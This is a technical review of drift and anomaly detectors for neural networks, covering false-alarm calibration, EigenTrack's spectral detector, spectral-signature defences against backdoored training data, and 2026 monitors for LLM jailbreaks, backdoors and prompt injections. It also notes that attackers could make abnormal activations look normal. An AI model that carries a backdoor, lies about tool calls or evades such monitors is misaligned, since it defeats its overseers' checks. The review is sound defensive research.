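*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features, drawing every daily batch from the reference data so that any alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI), a measure common in credit scoring that compares histograms rather than eigenvalues, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, 29 days with batches of 100, 12.2 days with 150 and 1.6 days with 200. The usual PSI threshold of 0.2 is the same for every batch size, although small batches give noisier histograms.

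In Singh's study, three statistical tests, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, averaged less than one false-alarm day per month at every batch size. This is surprisingly low, because testing 14 independent features at 5% each would give a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. This could happen if the software had already corrected for multiple tests in both cases. The PSI result is convincing, but the study does not show what the correction achieves.

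Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested detectors that monitor a model's errors, which requires correct labels. He used streams of 20,000 observations, only some of which changed halfway through. At default settings, the false-alarm rates of four standard detectors were 100% for EDDM, 65% for DDM, 18% for ADWIN and 13% for Page-Hinkley.

Oda then tried to tune each detector until it raised no false alarms on a set of unchanged streams. No setting he tried achieved this for DDM or EDDM. Page-Hinkley avoided false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every change in one type of stream. For his version of another monitor, WATCH, he found a setting with no false alarms on the calibration streams, but two of five new unchanged streams set it off. A spectral test calibrated on a handful of validation windows could fail in the same way.

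### Tests that remain valid at any time

Anytime-valid tests let an operator check the evidence after every window without inflating the false-alarm rate. They work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. The monitor by Zhou and colleagues is based on this idea. The operator starts with a stake of 1, and each window multiplies it by a factor whose expected value under the null hypothesis, given the earlier windows, is at most 1. The probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α if the null hypothesis is true. For example, raising an alarm when the stake reaches 20 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long monitoring lasts.

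To use the permutation test in this scheme, one can convert each window's p-value P into a factor of 1/(2√P). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, so two such windows in a row raise it from 1 to 25 and set off the alarm. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Each p-value must be valid given the earlier windows, which is only approximately true if every test reuses the same reference sample.

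When nothing changes, the stake typically shrinks by about 18% per window. After 50 quiet windows it is around 1/16,000 of its starting value, and an alarm would then take eight windows with p-values of 0.01, compared with two at the start. Oda recommends running several bets that start at different times and dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among them. In his experiments, a betting monitor without these staggered starts raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes than repeated ordinary tests, which have no valid false-alarm guarantee.

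The guarantee covers only the period up to the first alarm, after which Oda's monitor uses the recent data as its new reference and starts again. To limit false alarms over a system's whole life, Oda suggests giving the r-th period a share of the total false-alarm rate proportional to 1/r². For a total rate of 5%, the first period gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, so each alarm requires stronger evidence than the last.

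## Detection experiments with EigenTrack

Calibration controls a spectral monitor's false alarms, but testing whether the monitor catches unfamiliar inputs requires experiments with real inputs. The closest published experiment is EigenTrack, which Ettori and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026. EigenTrack follows the spectrum of a language model's activations while the model writes an answer, and uses it to predict whether the question was unfamiliar or, in a separate test, whether the answer is false (a "hallucination").

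### How the detector works

EigenTrack has four steps:

1. At each generated token, it joins the activation vectors of several layers into one long vector. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, Ettori's Chicago thesis, suggests using one layer in every three or four, because neighbouring layers have similar spectra.
2. It stacks the vectors of the most recent tokens and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance, without subtracting the mean. The main results use windows of 30 tokens.
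3. It condenses the eigenvalues into 22 features.
4. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory, turns the features into a probability that something is wrong.

EigenTrack's features include the sum of the five largest eigenvalues, the ratios between successive eigenvalues, and the skewness of the spectrum. They also include the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total. Entropy is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Two features measure the distance between the observed spectrum and the Marchenko-Pastur law. Another uses the Tracy-Widom law to measure how far the largest eigenvalue lies beyond the noise edge, and is the feature most similar to a spectral edge test.

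The recurrent network has only a few thousand weights and learns from sequences labelled as normal or anomalous. Unlike an edge test, it needs examples of the anomalies it is meant to detect, but it can learn whether an anomaly raises or lowers each feature.

### Data and scores

For OOD detection, the normal inputs come from WebQuestions, a set of everyday factual questions, and the anomalous inputs come from EurLex, a collection of European Union legal texts. The models write answers of up to 128 tokens. For hallucination detection, Ettori and colleagues use passages from HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers. They pair each passage with its own question or an unrelated one, and another language model judges whether the answer is consistent with the passage.

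They tried three kinds of recurrent network, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) performed best on every model. Its AUROC scores were:

| Model | Hallucination, all features | OOD, all features | OOD, best three features | OOD, worst three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 1B | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.666 |
| LLaMa 3B | 0.861 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.693 |
| LLaMa 7B | 0.894 | 0.924 | 0.807 | 0.724 |
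| Qwen 1.8B | 0.824 | 0.872 | 0.800 | 0.673 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.931 | 0.948 | 0.815 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.791 | 0.707 |
| LLaVa 7B (text and images) | 0.941 | 0.958 | 0.826 | 0.757 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.924 is good but still misses many anomalous inputs at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs were Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of everyday questions would catch about 65% of legal questions. At an AUROC of 0.807, the best that three features achieved on the same model, it would catch about a third.

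### A narrow lead, with the help of labels

Ettori and colleagues also compared EigenTrack with four standard OOD scores on the LLaMa models:

| Method | LLaMa 1B | LLaMa 3B | LLaMa 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| ODIN | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| Cosine distance | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| Energy score | 0.832 | 0.852 | 0.890 |
| Highest output probability | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.720 |

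On the largest model, EigenTrack's AUROC is only 0.003 higher than that of ODIN, a method based on adjusted output probabilities. With 1,000 test questions of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.92 would be about 0.006, so a lead this small could easily be due to chance. The leads on the smaller models are more convincing.

EigenTrack had an advantage over the four other methods because it was trained on labelled examples, including legal questions, while they used no OOD labels. Ettori and colleagues call the comparison fair because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but that does not remove the advantage. A fairer comparison would be with a simple classifier trained on the same labels, using the average activation vector of each answer.

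There is some reason to think such a classifier would do well. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that false answers mainly shift the mean of the hidden activations. Removing the direction of that shift reduced detection to chance in all nine conditions tested. The paper predicts that a well-regularized linear classifier should outperform methods that discard the raw activations, as EigenTrack does by keeping only eigenvalues. This evidence concerns false answers, but comparing means also detects a whole-window mean shift much better than a covariance test does.

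The choice of data limits the result further. Everyday and legal questions differ in topic, vocabulary and style, as will their answers, and any of these differences could change the spectrum. Telling the two sets apart is also much easier than noticing a gradual change in what users ask. Since EurLex is the only source of anomalous questions, the experiment can't show whether a classifier trained on legal questions would flag medical ones. It might not, because the directions the mean-shift study found in different datasets were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.12.

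Ettori and colleagues choose EurLex because they believe the models had not seen such text in pretraining. This may not be true, since European Union law is freely available online. It matters little for a monitor, though, because the legal questions differ from the reference data either way.

LLaVa's score is the highest in the table but deserves less weight than the others. According to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, the normal prompts asked LLaVa to describe a photograph, while the anomalous prompts asked it a legal question. If so, the detector may have learned to distinguish the two tasks. Ettori's Milan thesis, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, instead describes pairing both sets of questions with photographs, so it is unclear which setup produced the score.

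The hallucination test has a similar weakness. Most false answers come from passages paired with an unrelated question, so a detector could score well by recognizing the mismatch, whether or not the answer is false.

### Results with fewer features

Ettori and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the 1,540 possible combinations of three of the 22 features. In OOD detection, even the best combination scored 0.06 to 0.13 lower than the full set. On LLaMa 7B, the best combination scored 0.807, well below the 0.920 that cosine distance achieved without labels. A spectral edge test uses one number and no labels. The researchers did not run one alone, but these results give little reason to expect that it would match the full detector.

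The most informative combinations usually included the total or average of the eigenvalues, the leading eigenvalues, the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the gaps between intermediate eigenvalues. Because EigenTrack doesn't subtract the mean, the eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the activation vectors in the window. Part of the signal may therefore be that anomalous text produces longer or shorter vectors, and a monitor could measure vector length without computing a spectrum.

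Even the worst combinations scored 0.67 to 0.76, so nearly any summary of the spectrum distinguishes legal from everyday questions to some extent. On the hallucination data with LLaMa 3B, the ranking of features by importance was different for each type of network. The GRU relied mostly on the distance from the noise law, the leading gaps and entropy, whereas the simplest network also relied on the mean and median eigenvalue. Such differences would be expected if the features overlap heavily, and they make the rankings a poor guide to what changed in the activations.

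### Why shorter windows worked better

Ettori and colleagues found that shorter windows raised the AUROC for hallucination detection but took more computing time. They recommend windows of 25 to 50 tokens and say that estimates from shorter ones are noisy.

Theory predicts that longer windows should help a test that looks for a new direction of variance. In a single layer with p = 4,096, the direction must add 12.8 times the noise variance to produce an outlier eigenvalue in a window of 25 tokens, 9.1 times with 50 tokens, and 6.4 times with 100 tokens. Longer windows did not help the classifier, which suggests that it depends on something other than weak directions emerging from noise, such as how the features change from token to token. Shorter windows also give the recurrent network a longer sequence, because more of them fit into a 128-token answer.

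The AUROC was near chance after the first few generated tokens, rose fastest between 8 and 16 tokens, and levelled off after about 32. Ettori and colleagues conclude that signs of hallucination appear early. But the AUROC may have levelled off simply because a 30-token window is full by then.

### What the random matrix theory contributes

A 30-token window gives at most 30 non-zero eigenvalues, so EigenTrack's 22 features summarize at most 30 numbers. Joining eight layers of LLaMa 7B raises γ from 137 to about 1,090, and the variance that a new direction must add to be detectable rises from 11.7 to 33 times the noise variance. If the change affects all eight layers together, its variance increases eightfold, which would more than compensate for the higher threshold. But if it affects only one layer, including the other seven makes it harder to detect.

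EigenTrack measures distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law partly with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite if even one non-zero eigenvalue lies outside the law's narrow range. An implementation therefore has to smooth the spectrum or leave out some eigenvalues, and the feature's value depends on how it does so. The feature can still usefully measure how uneven the spectrum is, but it isn't a statistical test of the noise law. The problem with the Tracy-Widom feature is that similarity between tokens probably pushes the largest eigenvalue far past the noise edge in nearly every window, whether the input is familiar or not.

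The threshold for an outlier eigenvalue is also wrong. Ettori and colleagues describe the population covariance as σ²I plus directions with added variance θ, and require θ > σ²(1 + √γ). This is the correct threshold for the total variance along the direction. The added variance only has to exceed σ²√γ. The Milan thesis also treats the condition as equivalent to a population eigenvalue above the noise edge, σ²(1 + √γ)², which is far stricter. With σ² = 1 and 30 tokens, the total variance must exceed 12.7 in the correct version, 13.7 under the stated formula, and 161 under the supposed equivalent. (A derivation later in the same passage reaches the right answer, with θ now standing for the total variance.)

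These errors don't affect the reported scores, but they would matter to anyone who used the formulas to build an edge test.

### Do anomalies look more or less like noise?

A one-sided edge test works only if unfamiliar inputs raise the largest eigenvalue, and the EigenTrack papers give conflicting accounts of whether they do. The main hypothesis is that normal activations have a few strong directions, which fade as the model goes wrong, leaving a spectrum closer to noise. This would lower the largest eigenvalue relative to the others. But in its explanation of the theory, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* describes the effect of unfamiliar inputs as "correlated, low-rank perturbations", meaning new directions of variance added to a noisy background, which would raise the largest eigenvalue.

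The measurements seem just as contradictory. Ettori and colleagues plotted the features of true and false answers from LLaMa 3B over 80 steps. In false answers the five largest eigenvalues had a higher sum, which they interpret as variance concentrating in a few directions. But the spectra of false answers were also flatter and closer to the noise law, with higher entropy. Later in the paper, they cite the same plots as evidence of lower entropy and wider gaps between eigenvalues. The summary of the Milan thesis instead describes higher entropy and narrower gaps.

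The plotted results can all be true if the total variance is higher in false answers. Suppose that in a true answer the five largest eigenvalues add up to 80 and the other 25 add up to 20, while in a false answer the two sums are 90 and 60. The leading sum has risen, but its share of the total has fallen from 80% to 60%, so the spectrum is flatter and its entropy is probably higher. The median eigenvalue would rise too, as Ettori and colleagues observed. On this reading, variance increased in nearly every direction, and proportionally more in the weaker ones, so it did not become more concentrated.

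Whether an edge test detects such a change depends on how it sets the noise variance. Suppose the largest eigenvalue rises from 50 to 55 and the average eigenvalue rises from 3.3 to 5. A test with a fixed noise variance, estimated from validation data, would show an increase, but a test that divides the largest eigenvalue by the average would show a fall from 15 to 11. The division is meant to cancel harmless changes in scale, but here it would make the anomalous answers look more normal than the true ones. As an anomaly score, this ratio would have an AUROC below 0.5.

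EigenTrack avoids the problem because its labels show whether each feature rises or falls. An unsupervised test would have to check for both, and detecting a loss of variance along a single direction takes more live tokens than dimensions. For one layer of LLaMa 7B, that means pooling more than 32 full-length answers, so a window of 30 tokens is too short. The plots also cover false answers rather than legal questions, so they do not establish whether the features would rise or fall on unfamiliar inputs.

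### Later tests of activation spectra

No independent group appears to have published a replication of EigenTrack. Other tests of activation spectra mostly concern false answers or damaged models, but they provide evidence about the direction of the effect.

In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) tested a single spectral statistic without training a classifier. They counted how many singular values of a text's activation matrix (the square roots of the text's eigenvalues, up to scale) come within a chosen factor of the largest, and treated a high count as a sign of hallucination. False texts tended to have higher counts, which fits the reading that their leading directions hold a smaller share of the variance, but the effect was weak. On three models and two benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.67, even with the best layer reported for each model. At a false-positive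 rate of about 5%, the count detected only 12% to 18% of false texts. Raimondi and colleagues warn that long or complex texts can also raise the count.

The direction is not the same for every kind of anomaly. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1-8B ready-made answers with specific faults. They computed the entropy of the spectrum and a "hidden score", the average logarithm of the eigenvalues. Both should be higher for faulty answers. The AUROC scores, using the best layer in each case, were:

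| Fault in the answer | Hidden score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, mathematics only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Wrong number, three subjects mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Repeats itself with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Stops too early | 0.83 | 0.39 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Length probably explains much of this reversal. The entropy of m eigenvalues can be at most log m, so repeating an answer raises the limit and cutting it short lowers it. Repetition also produces nearly identical vectors, which create very small eigenvalues and lower the hidden score. EigenTrack's fixed window length keeps the entropy limit constant, but repetitive text would still affect its features.

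The second row of the table is more encouraging for detecting distribution shift. Wrong numbers became much harder to detect when Yeats and colleagues mixed mathematics, history and word-counting questions, because the scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Spectral statistics therefore change with the subject, which agrees with EigenTrack's higher detection scores for legal questions than for hallucinations. However, the three subjects used different question templates, so some of the difference may come from wording.

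Yeats and colleagues removed the effect of subject by comparing each answer with six copies containing slightly different numbers. This raised the hidden score's AUROC for small errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The method helps a team looking for errors, but it doesn't suit a monitor for unfamiliar subjects, because it removes the difference the monitor is meant to detect.

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, kept the text fixed and damaged the model instead. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples raised its prediction loss on other text by 75% compared with a healthy run. The effective rank of its activations, which is the exponential of the entropy that EigenTrack uses, nearly doubled, from 175 to 329. The largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5, while the total variance rose from 650 to 820. An alarm for a large top eigenvalue would therefore have been further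 from triggering after the damage, whether or not that eigenvalue was divided by the average eigenvalue.

Training with too high a learning rate also damaged the model, but some of the same spectral measures then moved the other way. Wang concludes that no direction chosen in advance is safe for every combination of damage and statistic. A monitor that watched several statistics in both directions detected all three kinds of damage in every trial, but it gave an earlier warning than measuring the prediction loss in only one of nine trials. It also failed its false-alarm test, because it raised an alarm on a healthy training run after its thresholds had been set on two others.

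## Flagging single inputs, and comparisons with other detectors

After an alarm on a window of 8,192 vectors, an operator needs to know which inputs to read. The eigenvector v that belongs to the outlier eigenvalue gives a simple way to find them. One projects each centred activation x onto v, squares the result, and ranks the inputs by

(vᵀx)².

The average of these scores over the window is exactly λ₁, so the top-ranked inputs contribute most to the alarm. In the two-sample test, v is the top eigenvector of F, and dividing each score by the reference variance vᵀS₂v makes the average equal λ₁ again. The ranking also helps expose false alarms. If one vector with a very large norm or a group of first tokens ranks highest, the inputs may be ordinary.

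In pure noise at γ = 0.5, these scores average 2.91 instead of 1. An operator who flagged every vector more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, expecting to flag 5%, would therefore flag about 25%. Finding v in one window and scoring inputs from another avoids this inflation.

### How well the ranking works

The eigenvector only partly overlaps with the true direction of the change, so the projection shrinks each input's deviation. Suppose p = 4,096, the background is pure noise, and a fraction of the inputs have the same vector added to their activations. The operator finds v in one window of 8,192 vectors and scores inputs from the next window, with a cutoff that flags 1% of ordinary inputs. The last column gives the result for the Mahalanobis distance with the same cutoff and an exactly known reference covariance.

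| Added variance | Share of inputs shifted | Length of each shift | Caught by projection | Caught by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 9.0 | 76% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 3.0 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.8 | 3% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 12.3 | nearly all | 25% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 4.1 | 71% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 2.4 | 24% | 1% |

An added variance of 0.8 is barely enough to produce an outlier eigenvalue, and the projection then keeps only 37% of each shift's length. At an added variance of 1.5, it keeps 76%. The share of inputs affected matters just as much, because a few large shifts can produce the same eigenvalue as many small ones, but only the large shifts are easy to trace to individual inputs.

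The Mahalanobis distance does worse because it adds up squared deviations in all 4,096 directions, and the noise in the 4,095 unshifted directions hides the shift. The projection first uses the whole window to find the shifted direction.

The table gives scores measured from the reference mean. If the operator used the window's mean instead and half the inputs had shifted, that mean would lie midway between the two groups and both would get the same scores. If more than half had shifted, the ordinary inputs would get the highest scores.

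### Spectral signatures in poisoned training data

Researchers have used this ranking to clean training data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds mislabelled training examples that contain a small mark, such as a coloured pixel. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen label to any input with that mark, and otherwise behaves normally.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 marked images to one label, trained a classifier, and recorded activations from one of its last layers. They then ranked the images under each label by the squared projection of their activations onto the top eigenvector, removed the highest-ranked ones, and retrained from scratch.

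In eight attacks with 250 poisoned images, the first model gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.8% of marked test images. The removal step left at most 57 poisoned images, and none in four of the attacks. After retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the ranking works. If neither the poisoned nor the clean examples have variance above σ² in any direction, the ranking separates almost all of the poisoned examples when the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share. At ε = 5%, this guarantee requires the means to be about 11σ apart, which adds 5.7σ² of variance between the groups. An added variance of 0.71σ² is enough to produce an outlier eigenvalue in equal-variance noise at γ = 0.5. As in the table above, finding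 the individual examples can take a much larger change than detecting that they exist.

For every label, the method removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the user expects. It has no alarm threshold, whether from random matrix theory or another source. If the user expects at most 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 images per label, and all those it removes from the nine clean labels are ordinary.

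### SPECTRE rescales the data first

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, showed that the ranking fails when the poisoned images stand out along a direction in which ordinary images vary little, because the top eigenvector then follows the ordinary variation. Their method projects the activations onto a small number k of leading directions and estimates the mean and covariance while limiting the influence of a poisoned minority. It then uses those estimates to rescale the data so that clean images vary about equally in every direction. Each image's final score combines its vector's projection onto the leading directions with the vector's overall length.

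The table shows how often marked test images received the attacker's label. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image has one of three marks, which spreads the change over several directions.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Top-eigenvector ranking | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
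| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

The simple ranking does much worse in the second row than in Tran and colleagues' own results with 250 images, so its success evidently depends on the details of the attack.

In an ablation on the three-pixel attack, Hayase and colleagues removed none of the 250 poisoned images without rescaling, 119 after rescaling with the ordinary covariance, and 245 after rescaling with the robust estimate. The ordinary covariance includes the poisoned images, so rescaling with it shrinks the variance they add. The two-sample edge test avoids this problem if its reference sample is clean.

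SPECTRE also has too few samples for the guarantee on its robust estimate, which requires a number proportional to p². The activations have p = 4,096 coordinates, and each label has only about 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues therefore searched over k, the number of directions, up to about 100. No single value worked for every attack, because one needed at most 55 directions and another needed at least 85.

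SPECTRE also removes a fixed number of images. It treats the label with the highest average score as the poisoned one, which was correct in every experiment where the attack worked on more than a third of marked images. But this rule always selects a label, even when the data is clean.

Both methods remain in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the original ranking to models of computer code. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses SPECTRE to filter out malicious participants when many parties train a model together.

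### RankFeat and the leading singular value

*RankFeat* (Song, Sebe and Wang, 2022) is the closest of these methods to shift detection. An image classifier computes an activation vector for each location in an image, so a single image supplies a small window of vectors. Song and colleagues found that the largest singular value of this window tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. They subtract the corresponding component from the window, pass the remainder through the rest of the network, and compute an "energy" score, log Σ exp(yⱼ), where yⱼ is the network's output for class j. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar.

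RankFeat was tested on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with four other image collections as the unfamiliar data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, RankFeat missed 37% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 71% for the energy score without RankFeat's subtraction and 82% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Later comparisons are much less favourable. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives RankFeat an average AUROC of 0.53 on ImageNet with a different network, against 0.84 for the energy score. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, its AUROC for very different images was 0.38, so it rated them as more normal than the ordinary ones. A method that relies on unfamiliar images having a larger leading singular value can therefore point the wrong way on another network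 or dataset. (Song, Wang and Sebe (2023), in *RankFeat&RankWeight*, extended the idea to the network's weights.)

RankFeat uses no random-matrix threshold either, but Song and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Marchenko-Pastur law. They found almost the same value in the last block for ordinary images (18.36) and unfamiliar ones (18.24). This is a poor sign for detectors such as EigenTrack that use this distance as a feature.

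The experiment is weaker evidence about an edge test than it seems, because RankFeat does not subtract the mean. The activations in these networks are never negative, so the leading component largely follows the average activation vector. A larger singular value may only mean that an image produces stronger activations overall.

### Classifier outputs and kernel tests

The simplest detectors use only the model's outputs, for example by flagging an image when the highest class probability is low. *RankOOD* (2025) compares several detectors on a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. In its tests, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the highest class probability missed 55% of images from similar collections and 59% from very different ones. The Mahalanobis distance missed 84% and 72%, and RankFeat missed 81% and 69%. Both of these methods use activations, so using activations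 doesn't guarantee better detection than using the outputs alone.

A variant that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers missed 3% of handwritten digits but 97% of photographs of places. An average over test collections can hide differences this large, and a team can't know in advance which kind of shift it will face.

Kernel two-sample tests work on batches, so they are closer rivals to an edge test. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity between two vectors. With x and x′ drawn from the live data and y and y′ from the reference, the test estimates

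E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It is large when vectors resemble their own sample more than the other one. Shuffling whole conversations between the samples gives the threshold, just as it does for λ₁.

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. With k = xᵀy, the expression equals the squared distance between the two means. With k = (xᵀy)² and data centred at zero, it equals the sum of the squared entries of Σ₁ − Σ₂. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − y|²/2h²), can detect any kind of difference given enough data. But in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distances between noise vectors typically differ by only about 2%, so with h set near the typical distance, the kernel is almost linear and the test responds mainly to shifts of the mean.

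Suppose the activations are rescaled to variance 1 in every direction, with 8,192 live and 40,960 reference vectors. For Gaussian data, the kernel test with the squared kernel detects a rise in variance along one direction about half the time when the variance reaches 2.4 times its old value. The ratio test detects the rise equally often at about 2.0 times. If ten directions each gain 50% in variance, though, the kernel test detects the change about two thirds of the time, while the largest eigenvalue of F stays at the edge. Kernel tests are therefore better for shifts of the mean and changes spread over many directions, while the edge test is better for a change in a single direction.

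### Language-model monitors in 2026

Recent benchmarks test single-input detectors on language models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced MOOD, which measures how well monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on a restricted dataset. They then tested these models on seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They set each detection threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

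Some monitors added a second score: the conversation's perplexity, or the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activation. The results for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, were:

| Monitor | Unsafe conversations flagged | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
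| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The distance helped most with jailbreaks, raising the share flagged from 46% to 65%. It helped little with insecure code, where the share rose from 0% to 1.8%.

Feng and colleagues count the Swahili conversations as false positives because they are harmless, but for a distribution shift monitor they are correct detections, since the reference data was almost entirely in another language. A distance computed from a single input, rather than a batch, can therefore be very sensitive to a large shift.

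In the last row of the table, adding only twenty Swahili conversations to the reference sample increased the variance along the directions that distinguish Swahili enough to bring the distance of other Swahili conversations below the threshold. This is an easy way to remove false positives, as Feng and colleagues say, but a few unnoticed anomalies in a reference sample could hide later ones in the same way. The two-sample edge test has the same weakness, because a higher reference variance lowers the ratio.

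The gain also depended on using the activation at the last token of the conversation. When the monitor averaged activations over all tokens, it flagged 39.3% of unsafe conversations, hardly more than the guard model alone. An edge test that pools every token may similarly lose information, so a window with one last-token vector per conversation is worth trying.

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) built a detector from only 200 clean examples. They take the change in the last prompt token's activation from each layer to the next, and standardize each coordinate of that change separately. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score, which gives 28 to 48 scores in all. They then compute the Mahalanobis distance of this list of scores. Treating the coordinates separately ignores their correlations,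 but it avoids inverting a covariance matrix with thousands of dimensions.

Across 56 combinations of backdoor, task and model, an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts escaped detection, depending on the model. These averages exclude two failed cases, and including them raises the highest average to 9.4%.

Min and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10% but got 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests, 13% to 22% for jailbreaks, and 13% to 19% for prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model is processing). They attribute the excess to random variation in a small sample, but that should have put some of the rates below 10%. A more likely cause is that their leave-one-out procedure refits only the final step. The averages and standard deviations of the individual coordinates still include the held-out example, which makes that example look slightly more normal than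 a new input would. Min and colleagues also found that a threshold set on general instructions does not carry over to email or questions about code.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents the hardest case for activation distances. Its method makes many small changes to a model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. If the model processes an input normally, the loss should change as it does for trusted examples. If the input activates a backdoor, the loss should change differently.

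In one test, the backdoor responded to any user whose biography showed that they were a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, while the new method reached 0.982. With a simple trigger phrase that the model had learned well, the gap was much smaller, at 0.943 against 1.000. Keenan and colleagues do not fix a false-alarm rate in advance, though they suggest setting one from the trusted examples. Their method also needs much more computation, so they propose using a cheap activation monitor to choose which inputs to examine. (Deliberate evasion is a weakness of any activation-based detector, including an edge test, because an attacker may be able to make abnormal activations resemble normal ones.)

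### Where an edge test could help

None of these studies runs a spectral edge test on a deployed model or compares one with other detectors on the same inputs, so the test's possible advantages are supported only by theory.

Spectral edge tests don't need labelled anomalies. This is an advantage over guard models and trained detectors such as EigenTrack, but not over the Mahalanobis distance or Min and colleagues' detector, which don't need them either. Min and colleagues' false-alarm rates are a reason to want a threshold computed from sample sizes alone, but real activations often violate the assumptions behind that threshold.

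The edge test's clearest advantage is in detecting a small change that many inputs share. Averaging single-input distances over a window doesn't detect such a change as reliably. In the running example of pure noise with 8,192 vectors, an added variance of 1.5 along one direction raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance by 1.5, but that average has a standard deviation of about 1. A 5% test on the average would catch the change less than half the time, while the edge test would almost never miss it.

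The other detectors can flag an input before the model answers and may need only a few hundred reference examples, whereas an edge test on all 4,096 coordinates needs thousands of vectors in each sample. Running the edge test on Min and colleagues' layer scores could combine the two approaches. A model with 32 layers gives 32 scores per prompt, so p = 32. With 200 reference prompts and 800 live ones, the ratio test could in theory detect a 1.71-fold increase in variance along one direction. Correlations between layers would cancel in the ratio, and prompts from different users are much closer to independent than neighbouring tokens are.
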